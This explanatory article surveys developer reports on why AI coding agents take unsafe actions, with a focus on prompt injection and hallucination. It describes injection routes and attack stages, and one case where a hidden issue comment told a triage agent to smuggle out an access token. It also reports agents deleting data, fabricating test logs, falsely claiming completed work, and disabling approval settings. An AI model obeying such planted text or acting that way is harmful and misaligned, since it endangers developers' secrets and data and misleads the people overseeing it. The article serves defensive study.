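# Prompt injection and hallucination as causes of unsafe actions by AI coding agents: what developers report

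## Coding agents and what counts as an unsafe action

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services for a developer. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in anywhere from a handful of operations to hundreds. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used a coding agent at work every day.

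Developers report that coding agents sometimes delete data, leak passwords and keys, or make changes nobody asked for. Prompt injection and hallucination are two of the causes. In prompt injection, text from someone with no authority to instruct the agent causes it to follow that person's wishes instead of the developer's. In hallucination, the model's output states or assumes something that neither the text it received nor the real environment supports.

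Much of the reported damage comes from neither prompt injection nor hallucination. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: prompt injection, an honest mistake about how far the action reaches, a misaligned model with its own goal, and overeagerness, where the agent pursues the developer's goal further than the developer would approve. Some honest mistakes are hallucinations. Anthropic, however, blames overeagerness for the incidents it cites from its own log: one agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

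### The agent's loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes it an agent by assembling its input, running its tool calls and enforcing permissions. The model and the harness work in a loop, which Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step, whoever wrote it. In Codex, the context includes a system message, tool definitions, general instructions, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the developer, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The developer's own request comes last. Claude Code also loads a rule file, a project file that gives standing instructions to coding agents.

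The model then produces either a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness. In Bolin's example, the tool call names the tool "shell", gives the command `cat README.md` and specifies the folder to run it in. Nothing happens on the machine until the harness carries out the request.

Before running a tool call, the harness checks it against its permission rules. It can allow the call, refuse it, or show an approval prompt, which asks the developer to allow it. A second model now often makes this decision instead of the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on most of its plans would start with a classifier reviewing actions, partly because users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar agent for Codex that makes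 decisions that would otherwise go to the developer.

If the call passes, the harness runs it, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. Bolin points out that in Codex the old input is an exact prefix of the new one, so a tool's output from step three is still in the context at step thirty. When the context grows too long, however, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can remove instructions from early in the conversation.

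### One harmless task

Anthropic's guide breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six steps. The table shows these steps in Claude Code's manual mode, where the harness needs the developer's approval before it edits files or runs most commands.

| Step | Permission check | What joins the context |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite | Approval prompt | Names of the failing tests, error messages |
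| Read the error output | None: the text is already in the context | Nothing new |
| Search for the relevant source files | None: searching changes nothing | File names and matching lines |
| Read those files | None inside the project folder | The files' full text, comments included |
| Edit the faulty file | Approval prompt | Confirmation of the edit |
| Run the tests again | Approval prompt, unless the developer has already allowed the command | The new test results |

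The developer clicks three times at most and gets a working test suite. The same six steps include both points where prompt injection and hallucination can cause harm.

One opening is the right-hand column. The developer wrote one short request, and almost everything added to the context afterwards comes from elsewhere. A source file may contain a stranger's comment, and an error message may come from a library the developer has never read. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* cautions that retrieved content is not automatically a trustworthy instruction, even when the developer authorised the service that supplied it. The model has no firm way to enforce that distinction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that requests, project files and outside data all reach the model as a single stream of tokens (the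 small units into which software splits text), with no structural boundary between instruction and data. Bolin's account qualifies this a little, because Codex labels the messages in its initial input with roles, in descending order of priority, and gives tool output its own type. But a role only indicates how much weight the text should have, and does not make the harness refuse a tool call that a stranger's comment prompted.

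Unsafe actions can also arise when the model lacks information. Suppose an error message shows that a module is missing, and nothing in the context identifies the package that supplies it. The model could look the package up with a tool or end its turn with a question to the developer. It could also produce an installation command with a plausible package name. The permission check would not catch a nonexistent package, because it only determines whether the agent may run the command. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

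### Why the agent holds the developer's privileges

An agent on a developer's own machine normally runs commands under the developer's user account, so the operating system applies the same file permissions as it does to commands the developer types. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code can use the terminal to run any command the developer could.

GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes how much its coding agents can access. GitLab confines the agents' built-in file operations to the project's repository, but the shell commands they run can reach every file, inside or outside it. The agents can also make network requests from the workstation and read all but three of the shell session's environment variables, where many developers keep passwords and access keys.

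Convenience is one reason for this, and the work itself is another. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that ordinary programs read configuration files from outside the project and that package managers write to global folders. A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, regardless of the command's text, so it can block legitimate test suites and builds.

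Some harnesses do start with narrower access. By default, OpenAI turns network access off for Codex and typically limits it to the current project folder. But an agent can still gain the developer's wider privileges. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool and leaves other tools to enforce their own limits. Those include tools from MCP servers, helper programs that connect to an agent through the Model Context Protocol and supply it with tools and data. Zhong and colleagues add that when a command fails inside a sandbox, some harnesses ask the developer whether to run it again without one. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and in manual mode Claude Code enforces its project-folder boundary by asking the developer for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that once the developer approves a shell command, it can write anywhere the user's account can.

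Inherited privileges can make small errors very damaging. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but didn't escape the tilde. Command shells read an unescaped tilde as the user's home directory, and the command had permission to delete that directory, so it did. The incident involved no attacker and no invented file.

Earlier AI coding tools could make similar errors, but they only suggested a line or a function, which the developer read before deciding whether to use it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) call the shift from suggestion to execution the primary source of the risks they study, because a model's error can now change code, configuration or infrastructure before any person intervenes. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent did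 not check the size of the data or the price tiers. It created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated services the developer already had, without giving any warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

Reviewing an agent's actions after they happen gives weaker protection than reviewing them beforehand. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that edits may already be on disk when developers review them, and that stopping a request does not undo commands that have finished.

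### What counts as an unsafe action

An unsafe action is a tool call that destroys, exposes or changes something the developer did not authorise the agent to affect, whatever the cause. It can result from an attacker's text, a fact the agent invented, or a misplaced tilde in a shell command.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what a developer has authorised. Authorisation has to cover what a request plainly involves as well as what it states. For example, a developer who asks an agent to make failing tests pass has authorised the necessary edit, even without naming the file. Anthropic's classifier is stricter and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. This suits an automatic check, since a wrong refusal usually means only one more attempt. It is too strict for judging an incident afterwards, which should depend on what the developer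 could reasonably have expected the request to affect.

Approving a command also doesn't mean that the developer has authorised everything it does. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an approval prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. If the script deletes a folder, the developer has approved the command without authorising the deletion.

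If a developer tells an agent to delete a folder and later needs it back, the deletion is not an unsafe action, because the developer authorised it. Zhong and colleagues likewise exclude reports in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action. When Anthropic graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicit the user's request was. Vague requests are harder to classify. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The request authorised some deletion, but the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

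An unrequested deletion counts as an unsafe action even if the developer can reverse it. Suppose an agent deletes a file it was supposed to rename, and the developer restores it in seconds from git, the version-control program that keeps earlier states of a project. The agent still destroyed something it had no authority to delete, and recovery was easy only because the developer had already saved the file to git. If the file had contained a morning's changes not yet saved to git, the same command would have destroyed them. If recoverability were part of the definition, whether a tool call was unsafe would depend on what the developer had saved beforehand.

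A measure of severity should account for whether the harm can be undone. Al Hasan and Biswas's five-point scale reserves the top score for immediate, irreversible harm and gives a four to severe failures that a developer can repair with extensive manual work. Such a scale is still needed even when an agent can undo its edits automatically. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, but restoring the copy cannot reverse a change to a remote database or make a leaked password secret again.

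Insecure code that an agent has written but nobody has run usually falls outside the definition. If a developer asks for a login page and gets one with a security flaw, the agent has done an authorised job badly. The flaw may matter a great deal later, but it has not yet destroyed or exposed anything. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* investigates whether agents copy weaknesses from existing code into new code, which is a question about software quality.

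If the agent runs its own faulty code, as it does in the last step of the test task, and the code erases a database, the tool call that ran it is an unsafe action. An edit can also be an unsafe action before anything runs, if it changes something outside the request. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which hidden text in a source file could lead the agent to rewrite the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. They also found that blocking an agent's access to the terminal did not fully stop attacks, since the agent could write malicious commands into source files that the developer would later run. In a list of changed lines, a planted command can look much like an accidental mistake, and telling them apart requires the original request as well as the code.

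## What developers have reported, and how the reports were counted

Developers who lose files or leak keys through an agent often post about it on Reddit or file an issue on the tool's GitHub page. Two studies from 2026 sorted hundreds of these reports into categories. Both contain more reports of agents breaking an explicit instruction or setting than of prompt injection or hallucination. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers found the reports and what they counted as injection or hallucination.

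### From 1.1 million Reddit posts to 297

Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied security and privacy problems with coding tools built around a language model, including Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They began with about 1.1 million posts from January 2023 to March 2026, collected from 46 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums).

A language model, GPT-OSS:20B, screened the posts first. The researchers developed its prompt using 20 hand-picked posts and designed it to accept doubtful posts, because people would check every accepted post but would normally never see rejected ones. The model accepted 3,801 posts.

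Two authors then independently read the title and body of all 3,801 posts. They agreed that 431 were relevant and 3,344 were not. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two people always agree, was 0.967. The whole team discussed the other 26 posts and kept 15, for a final total of 446. This kappa covers only the decision about relevance, not how consistently the authors later sorted the posts into categories.

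The team also checked the model's decisions on 100 accepted and 100 rejected posts from months they had not consulted when writing the prompt. Of the accepted posts, 21 were relevant, and none of the rejected ones were. They read another 200 rejected posts and found none relevant, so they concluded that the risk of missing relevant posts was low.

The model rejected more than a million posts, and an audit of 300 of them found none that had been wrongly rejected. If those 300 are representative, up to about 1% of the rejections could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. One percent of a million is 10,000 posts, more than twenty times the number the researchers kept. The real number may be close to zero, but the audit is too small to establish that. The model was filtering for security and privacy problems, so it would probably miss complaints about hallucination more often than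 posts with "prompt injection" in the title. A developer who complains that an agent invented a function and broke the build may never mention security.

A post passed the relevance test if it "reported, questioned, or warned about" a security or privacy issue, so the 446 posts can include questions, warnings and retold news as well as first-hand incidents. Akhond and colleagues say elsewhere that every retained post reported a real issue a developer had experienced, but their criteria do not require this.

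Of the 446 posts, 252 concerned security only, 149 privacy only and 45 both, so 297 concerned security. A post received several labels only if it explicitly described several distinct problems. For example, one user reported that Cursor had bypassed an exclusion file and modified the files that the exclusion file was supposed to protect. That post received one label for the unauthorised modification and another for the broken constraint. A post that described only silent file deletion received one label. Because 27 of the security posts have two security labels, the percentages add up to more than 100.

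### What the Reddit posts describe

Unauthorised file operations are the largest security category, at 43.1% of the 297 posts. Most of these posts concern deletion, which accounts for 28.3% of all posts, or about 84. (The approximate post counts here are calculated from the published percentages.) Operational problems, such as damage to live databases, make up 23.9%, and unsafe generated code 18.2%. Violations of constraints set by the user account for 16.5%, or about 49 posts, and third-party tools for 4.7%.

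Both causes belong to these larger categories. The researchers coded prompt injection in 2.7% of the security posts (about eight) and "hallucination-driven unsafe behaviour" in 7.7% (about 23).

These figures probably miss some cases, because many of the other labels describe what happened without giving a cause. If a developer describes only a deleted folder, the post counts as a deletion. Akhond and colleagues deliberately did not label problems that a post only implied. This keeps the coding close to what people wrote, but limits the eight and the 23 to posts where the cause was clear enough to label.

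The hallucination label is also fairly loose. It covers code, commands and behaviour based on an incorrect understanding of the context. In the paper's example, a user says that Cursor starts to hallucinate after about ten rounds of dialogue and secretly changes code outside the requirements. Developers use "hallucinate" both when an agent invents something and when it does more than the user asked, and this report could describe either.

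The example posts also differ in whether they describe first-hand experience. The prompt injection example is a user's summary of the Amazon Q case, which was already public, and the examples for MCP servers and unsafe tools are warnings about possible attacks. The user who complained about Cursor, by contrast, was describing their own sessions. The authors chose these few examples for illustration, so the examples can't establish what proportion of each group is first-hand. The published percentages don't separate first-hand reports from other posts either, so the count of eight injection posts doesn't show that eight developers were attacked.

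### How many posts could describe injection

The count for prompt injection also depends on which risks the researchers classified as prompt injection. Akhond and colleagues put risks from MCP servers (2.0%, about six posts) and unsafe tool execution (2.4%, about seven) in the category for third-party tools. Some of these posts describe injection under another name. One warns of "tool poisoning" by malicious MCP servers, which the researchers note could embed hidden instructions.

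If every post in both groups described an injection and none already had the injection label, the total would rise from eight posts to 21, or 7.1% of the security posts. The whole third-party category is slightly larger than its two named parts, and adding all of it would give about 22 posts, or 7.4%, almost level with hallucination. The true number is probably lower, because the category also includes misconfigured servers, which don't require an attacker.

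A further 15.5% of the security posts, about 46, fall under "general security concerns". Some of these discuss how someone might manipulate an agent but report no incident. One user asks whether there is a standard for preventing the "infection" of Claude Code. Including these posts in the count would show how much developers talk about manipulation, which is a poor guide to how often it has harmed them.

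### The 547 failures on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas worked from GitHub issues, which tend to contain more technical detail than forum posts. They collected 16,586 issues from 13 projects and filtered them by a majority vote of three open-weight language models, which left 789 candidates. The primary author and two annotators reviewed these by hand, removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational impact, and confirmed 547 safety failures.

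The Reddit filter favoured completeness and let in a lot of irrelevant material, so people kept only 12% of what it accepted. People confirmed 69% of the GitHub candidates. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their GitHub filter favoured precision over completeness and may have left out poorly documented incidents.

They tested the category labels more carefully. The first author built an initial scheme from published research and 118 issues, then trained the two annotators on another 100. On test sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators' labels agreed with the first author's, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. This agreement shows that the annotators had learned the scheme, but not that another team would have devised the same one. The three then coded the remaining issues independently and settled disagreements by discussion. As on Reddit, an incident could have several labels.

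Most of the 13 projects are repositories for language models such as Code Llama and StarCoder, not for agents. The researchers also considered six agent frameworks but excluded them because their issue trackers mostly concerned interface bugs and local setup errors. They say the incidents are concentrated in a few active tools, and every issue they cite individually comes from Claude Code. The counts may therefore reflect Claude Code more than coding agents in general.

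The most common failure was violating an explicit instruction or constraint, which happened in 221 incidents (40.4%). The next most common were destructive operations, in 134 incidents, and bypassing access controls, in 100. In 89 incidents, the agent lost track of the project's state or of constraints set earlier in the session.

In many incidents, the agent also gave false reports about its own work. In 86, it claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "deception", a term they use to describe the output without making any claim about intent. They coded another 53 incidents as fabrication, in which the agent also produced false evidence, such as a made-up test log. In a further 50, it presented flawed or unverified work with unwarranted confidence.

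Only 12 labels were for invented technical facts. Ten were for nonexistent functions or attributes of real libraries, one was for an invented package, and one was for an invented feature of the developer's machine.

### Tasks and severity

Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the GitHub incidents. Bug fixing led to 125 constraint violations and 77 destructive operations, while setup or configuration led to 90 constraint violations and 65 destructive operations. Documentation was involved in 46 incidents and optimisation in 18.

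Al Hasan and Biswas argue that failures increase with the amount of write access a task requires, and recommend stricter limits for bug fixing and configuration. Their data cannot establish that increase, because developers may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation, and nobody recorded the tasks that went well. They acknowledge in their discussion of limits that the figures show concentrations among reported incidents and cannot give the probability of failure for a task.

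The severity scores avoid part of this problem because they compare cases where something went wrong. On the five-point scale, 65.1% of the bug-fixing incidents and 68.4% of the setup incidents scored four or five. More than half of the documentation and optimisation incidents scored three or less. This fits the argument that write access makes failures worse, although a developer might report a small error in a configuration file and ignore an equally small one in a help page.

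Across all tasks, 176 incidents scored four and 150 scored five, so nearly 60% were severe. The most common consequence was degradation of a working system, which occurred in 411 incidents. Data loss occurred in 170, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48, and some incidents had several of these consequences. The share of severe incidents can't be applied to agents' mistakes in general, because a developer who loses three weeks' work has a stronger reason to file an issue than one who spots an unwanted edit and reverses it.

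### No category for an attacker

The 33 risk types in the GitHub study do not include prompt injection. Al Hasan and Biswas define operational safety as unintended harm that arises during benign, goal-directed use, and contrast it with work on malicious attacks. None of the incidents they describe from their dataset involves an attacker. They mention the Amazon Q case only as background from the press.

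We therefore can't infer how common injection is from its absence in the results. The study's definition would have excluded an issue that clearly described an attack. If the developer had not noticed the attack, the issue could have been included under another label. For example, 44 incidents are labeled as leaked secrets. If a hidden comment had caused one of those leaks, and the developer had reported only that the agent exposed a key, the people labeling the incidents would have had no reason to suspect injection.

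### Three ways to count hallucination

The total for hallucination in the same GitHub incidents differs greatly depending on whether it is counted as the failure itself or as a contributing factor. The 12 labels for invented functions, packages and machine details are for incidents in which the invention was itself the failure. Al Hasan and Biswas also coded the factors that contributed to each incident, and they found that hallucination contributed to 136 incidents, or 24.9%.

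The two counts differ because the first is of what went wrong and the second is of why. If an agent deletes a file because it wrongly believes the file is unused, the failure is a destructive operation and the contributing factor is a hallucination. The second count, which is eleven times the first, is more relevant to what causes unsafe actions.

It is also broader, because it includes any plausible but incorrect representation of the system's state, variables or architecture. The researchers' main example is an agent that relied on an eight-day-old rule file, concluded that a working login system was broken and proposed deleting it. If the old file described the supposed fault, the agent's error was relying on outdated information rather than making something up, and the two errors have different remedies.

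False reports account for a still larger total, with 189 labels for unsupported claims, fabrication and false assurance. Many of these statements are themselves hallucinations. But if an agent deletes a file and then falsely says it has restored it, that claim did not cause the deletion, though it can cause further harm if the developer believes it and carries on. The 136 is therefore a better starting point for counting the unsafe actions that hallucination caused, although some of those are cases of stale information.

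### A recount by mechanism

A third dataset allows a rough comparison. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues examined 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all from issues closed by 12 December 2025. They gave each bug a single root cause. The most common causes were errors in connecting to outside services and in configuration, and only 10% of bugs came from the model's logic or behaviour. Within that 10%, 145 bugs involved the model ignoring an explicit instruction, and 22 involved it referring to a feature or programming interface that didn't exist. The study has no category for prompt injection.

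Most of these bugs are unrelated to unsafe actions. Of the total, 38 were mainly about changes beyond the user's request and 41 about actions without authorisation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers under-report faults in the model, because they report whatever stops their work and tolerate or correct poor output. The ratio of 145 to 22 is therefore more informative than either figure as a share of all bugs. The ratio does not independently confirm the other GitHub study, because Claude Code supplied 2,343 of the 3,864 bugs and some of the same issues may appear in both datasets.

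| What the reports describe | Reddit security posts (297), Akhond and colleagues | GitHub safety failures (547), Al Hasan and Biswas | Bugs in three agents (3,864), Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instruction or setting | about 49 (16.5%) | 221 (40.4%) | 145 (3.8%) |
| Prompt injection, as labelled | about 8 (2.7%) | No category | No category |
| Prompt injection, including all posts on third-party tools | at most about 22 (7.4%) | No category | No category |
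| Hallucination, as labelled | about 23 (7.7%) | 12 (2.2%) | 22 (0.6%) |
| Hallucination, as a contributing factor | No count | 136 (24.9%) | No count |

Constraint violations have the highest count in all three columns, even when prompt injection and hallucination are defined more broadly. On Reddit, the highest count for injection and the count for hallucination add up to about 45 posts, compared with 49 for constraint violations. Adding the roughly four posts about untrusted software packages would close that gap, though most of those posts may not involve invented packages. On GitHub, there were 221 constraint violations, compared with 136 incidents in which hallucination was a factor.

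However, "constraint violation" describes what an agent did, which can have several causes. An agent might break a rule because it hallucinated an exception, because it followed instructions in a stranger's text, or because the rule was no longer in its context. The comparison shows that agents often crossed a limit the developer had stated, but hallucination or injection may have contributed to those violations.

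In some cases, the fault lies in the harness. Akhond and colleagues tried to reproduce a report that GitHub Copilot had read a file of passwords and keys despite a setting that excluded it. After two rounds of debugging a database connection, Copilot read the file and tried to modify it. The setting had failed to keep the agent out, even though the agent had not invented the file and nobody had planted an instruction to open it. The researchers attribute seven of their ten categories of security and privacy problems to the system around the model, two to the model itself and one to both. Because these are counts of categories, the share of posts that describe faults in the system may not be 70%.

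### Limits of developer reports

None of these datasets can show how often agents fail. The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3% of the GitHub issues collected, but an issue tracker contains few records of sessions that ended well. To calculate how often agents cause damage, researchers would need the total number of sessions or tool calls, which public reports don't include.

The same problem affects comparisons between products. Among the Reddit posts that name a tool, 130 mention Cursor, 89 Claude, 41 Codex and 31 Copilot. Cursor was also among the most discussed tools in the collection, with about 24,000 posts, so it would attract many complaints even if it were no more dangerous than the others. Reports from companies are probably scarce too, since a business that loses a database to an agent may prefer to handle the loss privately.

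The evidence is also getting old. The Reddit posts end in March 2026, and the latest GitHub incidents dated by Al Hasan and Biswas are from January 2026. In their monthly counts, cases of an agent losing track of earlier information peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to five by January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with larger contexts may explain the fall, but they cannot test this because issues do not consistently name the model version. Newer models could have shifted the balance between causes again.

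A successful prompt injection may leave the developer with nothing to report, which is the most serious gap in the injection counts. An agent can follow a hidden instruction to send a key to an outsider and still complete the developer's task. The developer sees working code and may never learn of the leak, or may learn of it too late to trace it. A hallucination is often easier to notice, because a command that refers to something nonexistent usually produces an error. Reports therefore probably undercount injection more than hallucination. However, publicity can inflate the injection count, because one well-known attack can lead to many posts from people it never affected. The available counts do not show which effect is larger.

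Finally, the researchers often had to infer why an agent acted as it did. Al Hasan and Biswas say that public issues rarely include execution traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent received and did. They examined 15 incidents to separate faults in the model from faults in the surrounding software, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software, a result they call preliminary.

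Some of the researchers' evidence about causes comes from the agents' own apologies. One agent commented out broken code instead of repairing it, and later told the developer that it had been "taking shortcuts". The researchers cite this as evidence of "reward exploitation", their term for pursuing a superficial measure of success, such as the disappearance of an error message. The commented-out code is good evidence of what the agent did, but the apology is much weaker evidence of why, because the model wrote it after the developer complained. A model can give a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it matches the process that led to the mistake. The 86 unsupported claims in the same dataset are a good reason to be cautious about anything an agent says about its own work.

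The most frequent factor in Al Hasan and Biswas's study is "instruction prioritisation failure", to which they attribute 244 incidents. The term means that the model gave too little weight to the developer's constraints compared with the main task. This explanation may be correct, but without a trace it is hard to distinguish from the observation that the agent broke a constraint. The instruction might instead have disappeared when the harness summarised a long conversation, or other text in the context might have contradicted it. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the full context at the step where the agent acted.

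## Prompt injection: how someone else's text becomes a command

To blame an unsafe action on prompt injection, an investigator needs evidence that the context contained untrusted text, meaning text from someone with no authority to instruct the agent, and that the agent did what that person wanted instead of what the developer wanted. If the agent ignored the text, the attack was only attempted, although researchers often call the text itself an injection whether or not it works.

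Whether an agent should treat a sentence in a document as a command depends on what the user asked it to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the line "Send the completed report to the address below." The line is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. But if the user only asked for a summary, the line is part of the material to summarize, and an agent that sends the report is obeying the wrong person.

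Untrusted text can also legitimately influence an agent's work. A developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug wants it to use the details in the report. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark study, treats this influence as improper when the agent departs from its task. Outside content can supply information and guidance, but it cannot by itself authorise the agent to do something else.

Injected text can be in plain view and sound harmless. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can use neutral language, for example by presenting an extra step as necessary for debugging.

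### Direct and indirect injection

An attacker can type instructions into the system, which is direct injection, or leave them in text the system will later read, which is indirect injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job candidate who has no access to the recruiter's software but hides an instruction in a CV telling the software to approve the candidate for interview.

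On a developer's own machine, the developer normally types the prompts, so injection against a coding agent is usually indirect. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less obvious on GitHub, where many agents start work whenever any account opens an issue. An outsider who opens one triggers the agent and supplies the text it reads, but the agent's task still comes from the project. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, treats these attacks as indirect.

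### One stream of tokens

Prompt injection works because the model receives everything as a single stream of tokens. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) illustrates this with a bug-fixing agent. The application takes a prompt *p*, which tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the relevant issues, joins it to the report *d*, and gives the model the combined string *p* ‖ *d*. If the reporter has written an instruction in *d*, the string contains two instructions, and nothing in its structure shows that only the first has authority.

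Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate so that the database never interprets them as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

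The role labels a harness attaches to text, such as "user" or "tool", help only if the model uses them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels. They placed the same passages of web text under different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages didn't change, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label.

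Ye and colleagues then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the classifier gave passages of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every label and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the writing style mattered far more than the label.

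The gardening conversation is a single case, but a larger test supports the explanation. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when they measured the most. This is a correlation, and confusion about roles doesn't make every attack work. Most of the models Ye and colleagues tested ignored an ordinary injected command. The researchers suspect that models often resist because they recognise a familiar attack, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones.

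### The confused deputy

A model that mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction can do little damage without privileges. Computer security has an older term, the confused deputy, for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone else.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and not the user's, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

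Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. He recommended capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write its debugging output using only the access the user had supplied.

A coding agent is in much the same position. It gets its privileges from the developer or the project, but some of the text guiding it comes from strangers, and the operating system checks only the privileges. Programmers could rewrite Tymshare's system to keep the two kinds of authority apart. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nobody can reliably separate them inside the model, and he recommends limiting what the surrounding system lets the model do.

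### Where a coding agent reads other people's text

| Place | Who can write there | How the text reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | On a public project, almost any GitHub user | Triage agents read new issues, and coding agents read the issues they are working on |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | Any contributor | Review agents read the description and the changes |
| README files | The project's maintainers | A visitor's agent reads them to learn how to use the project |
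| Rule files | Whoever wrote the file the developer imported | The harness often loads them automatically |
| Error logs | Authors of libraries, and anyone whose input appears in the log | The agent runs a command that fails, or the developer pastes in the log |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and sometimes its users | The agent fetches the page during a task |
| MCP tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | The harness supplies them so that the model can choose a tool |

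The list isn't complete. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf that let an attacker put instructions in a file's name.

A README attack targets a project's visitors and, as Nakibly and Babo explain, requires a maintainer willing to attack them. But an outsider can use an issue to reach the maintainers' agents, which often have access to a token that can change the repository, or to other secrets.

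Developers may overlook tool descriptions because they think of them as documentation. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes "tool poisoning", in which an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them while deciding how to use the tool. The tool's code can be harmless. An attacker can also offer a harmless tool and make it malicious after the developer has approved it.

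### From planted text to damage

An attack has to get through six stages, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. The attacker plants the text. This requires a place that the attacker can write to and the agent will read. An outsider can't use a private repository unless someone copies the text into it.
2. The agent reads the text. The harness has to put it in the context in a form the model can understand. The attack fails if the agent never opens the item, or if software removes the planted text first.
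3. The model treats the text as an instruction. The attack fails if the model treats it as information, for instance by reporting a suspicious comment and carrying on with its task.
4. The model makes a tool call. The agent needs a tool that can do what the attacker wants. An agent that can only label issues can't run a shell command, although a false label may be all the attacker needs.
5. The permission check lets the call pass. A rule may already allow the command, or a person or classifier may approve it. A refusal blocks that call, but the model may try another one.
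6. The call causes harm. Stealing a token is useful only if the token grants valuable access and the attacker can get hold of it.

The fifth stage is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues warn that developers tire of approval prompts and may accept a malicious command along with many routine edits. Liu and colleagues also report a software failure at this stage, in which older versions of Cursor could run some built-in shell commands even when the list of allowed commands was empty.

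An attack may also span several steps or sessions. Chang and colleagues describe attacks split between two web pages, each of which can look harmless on its own. They also discuss attacks that store a malicious rule in an agent's long-term memory. In a later session, the agent can load that rule into its context as trusted guidance. An investigator who examined only the later session might find no trace of the attacker.

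### A bug report for Gemini CLI

On 29 July 2026, someone opened issue #28575 in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the public repository for Google's coding agent. A maintainer reading the page saw an ordinary bug report saying that the program crashed on startup when an access key contained special characters.

The project's AI agents also received text that didn't appear on the finished page. GitHub stores issues as Markdown, a plain-text format that allows hidden comments, and Nakibly and Babo found one in the issue's raw text. In it, the attacker addressed the triage agent that looks for duplicate issues and claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode. The attacker then told the agent to use its shell tool to copy the workflow's GitHub access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it.

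The attacker had prepared carefully. The hidden text used the real name of the agent's shell tool, which Nakibly and Babo say appears only in the project's workflow definitions. The disguise would also have bypassed GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs. Because the visible text was a bug report, the maintainers had no reason to remove the issue.

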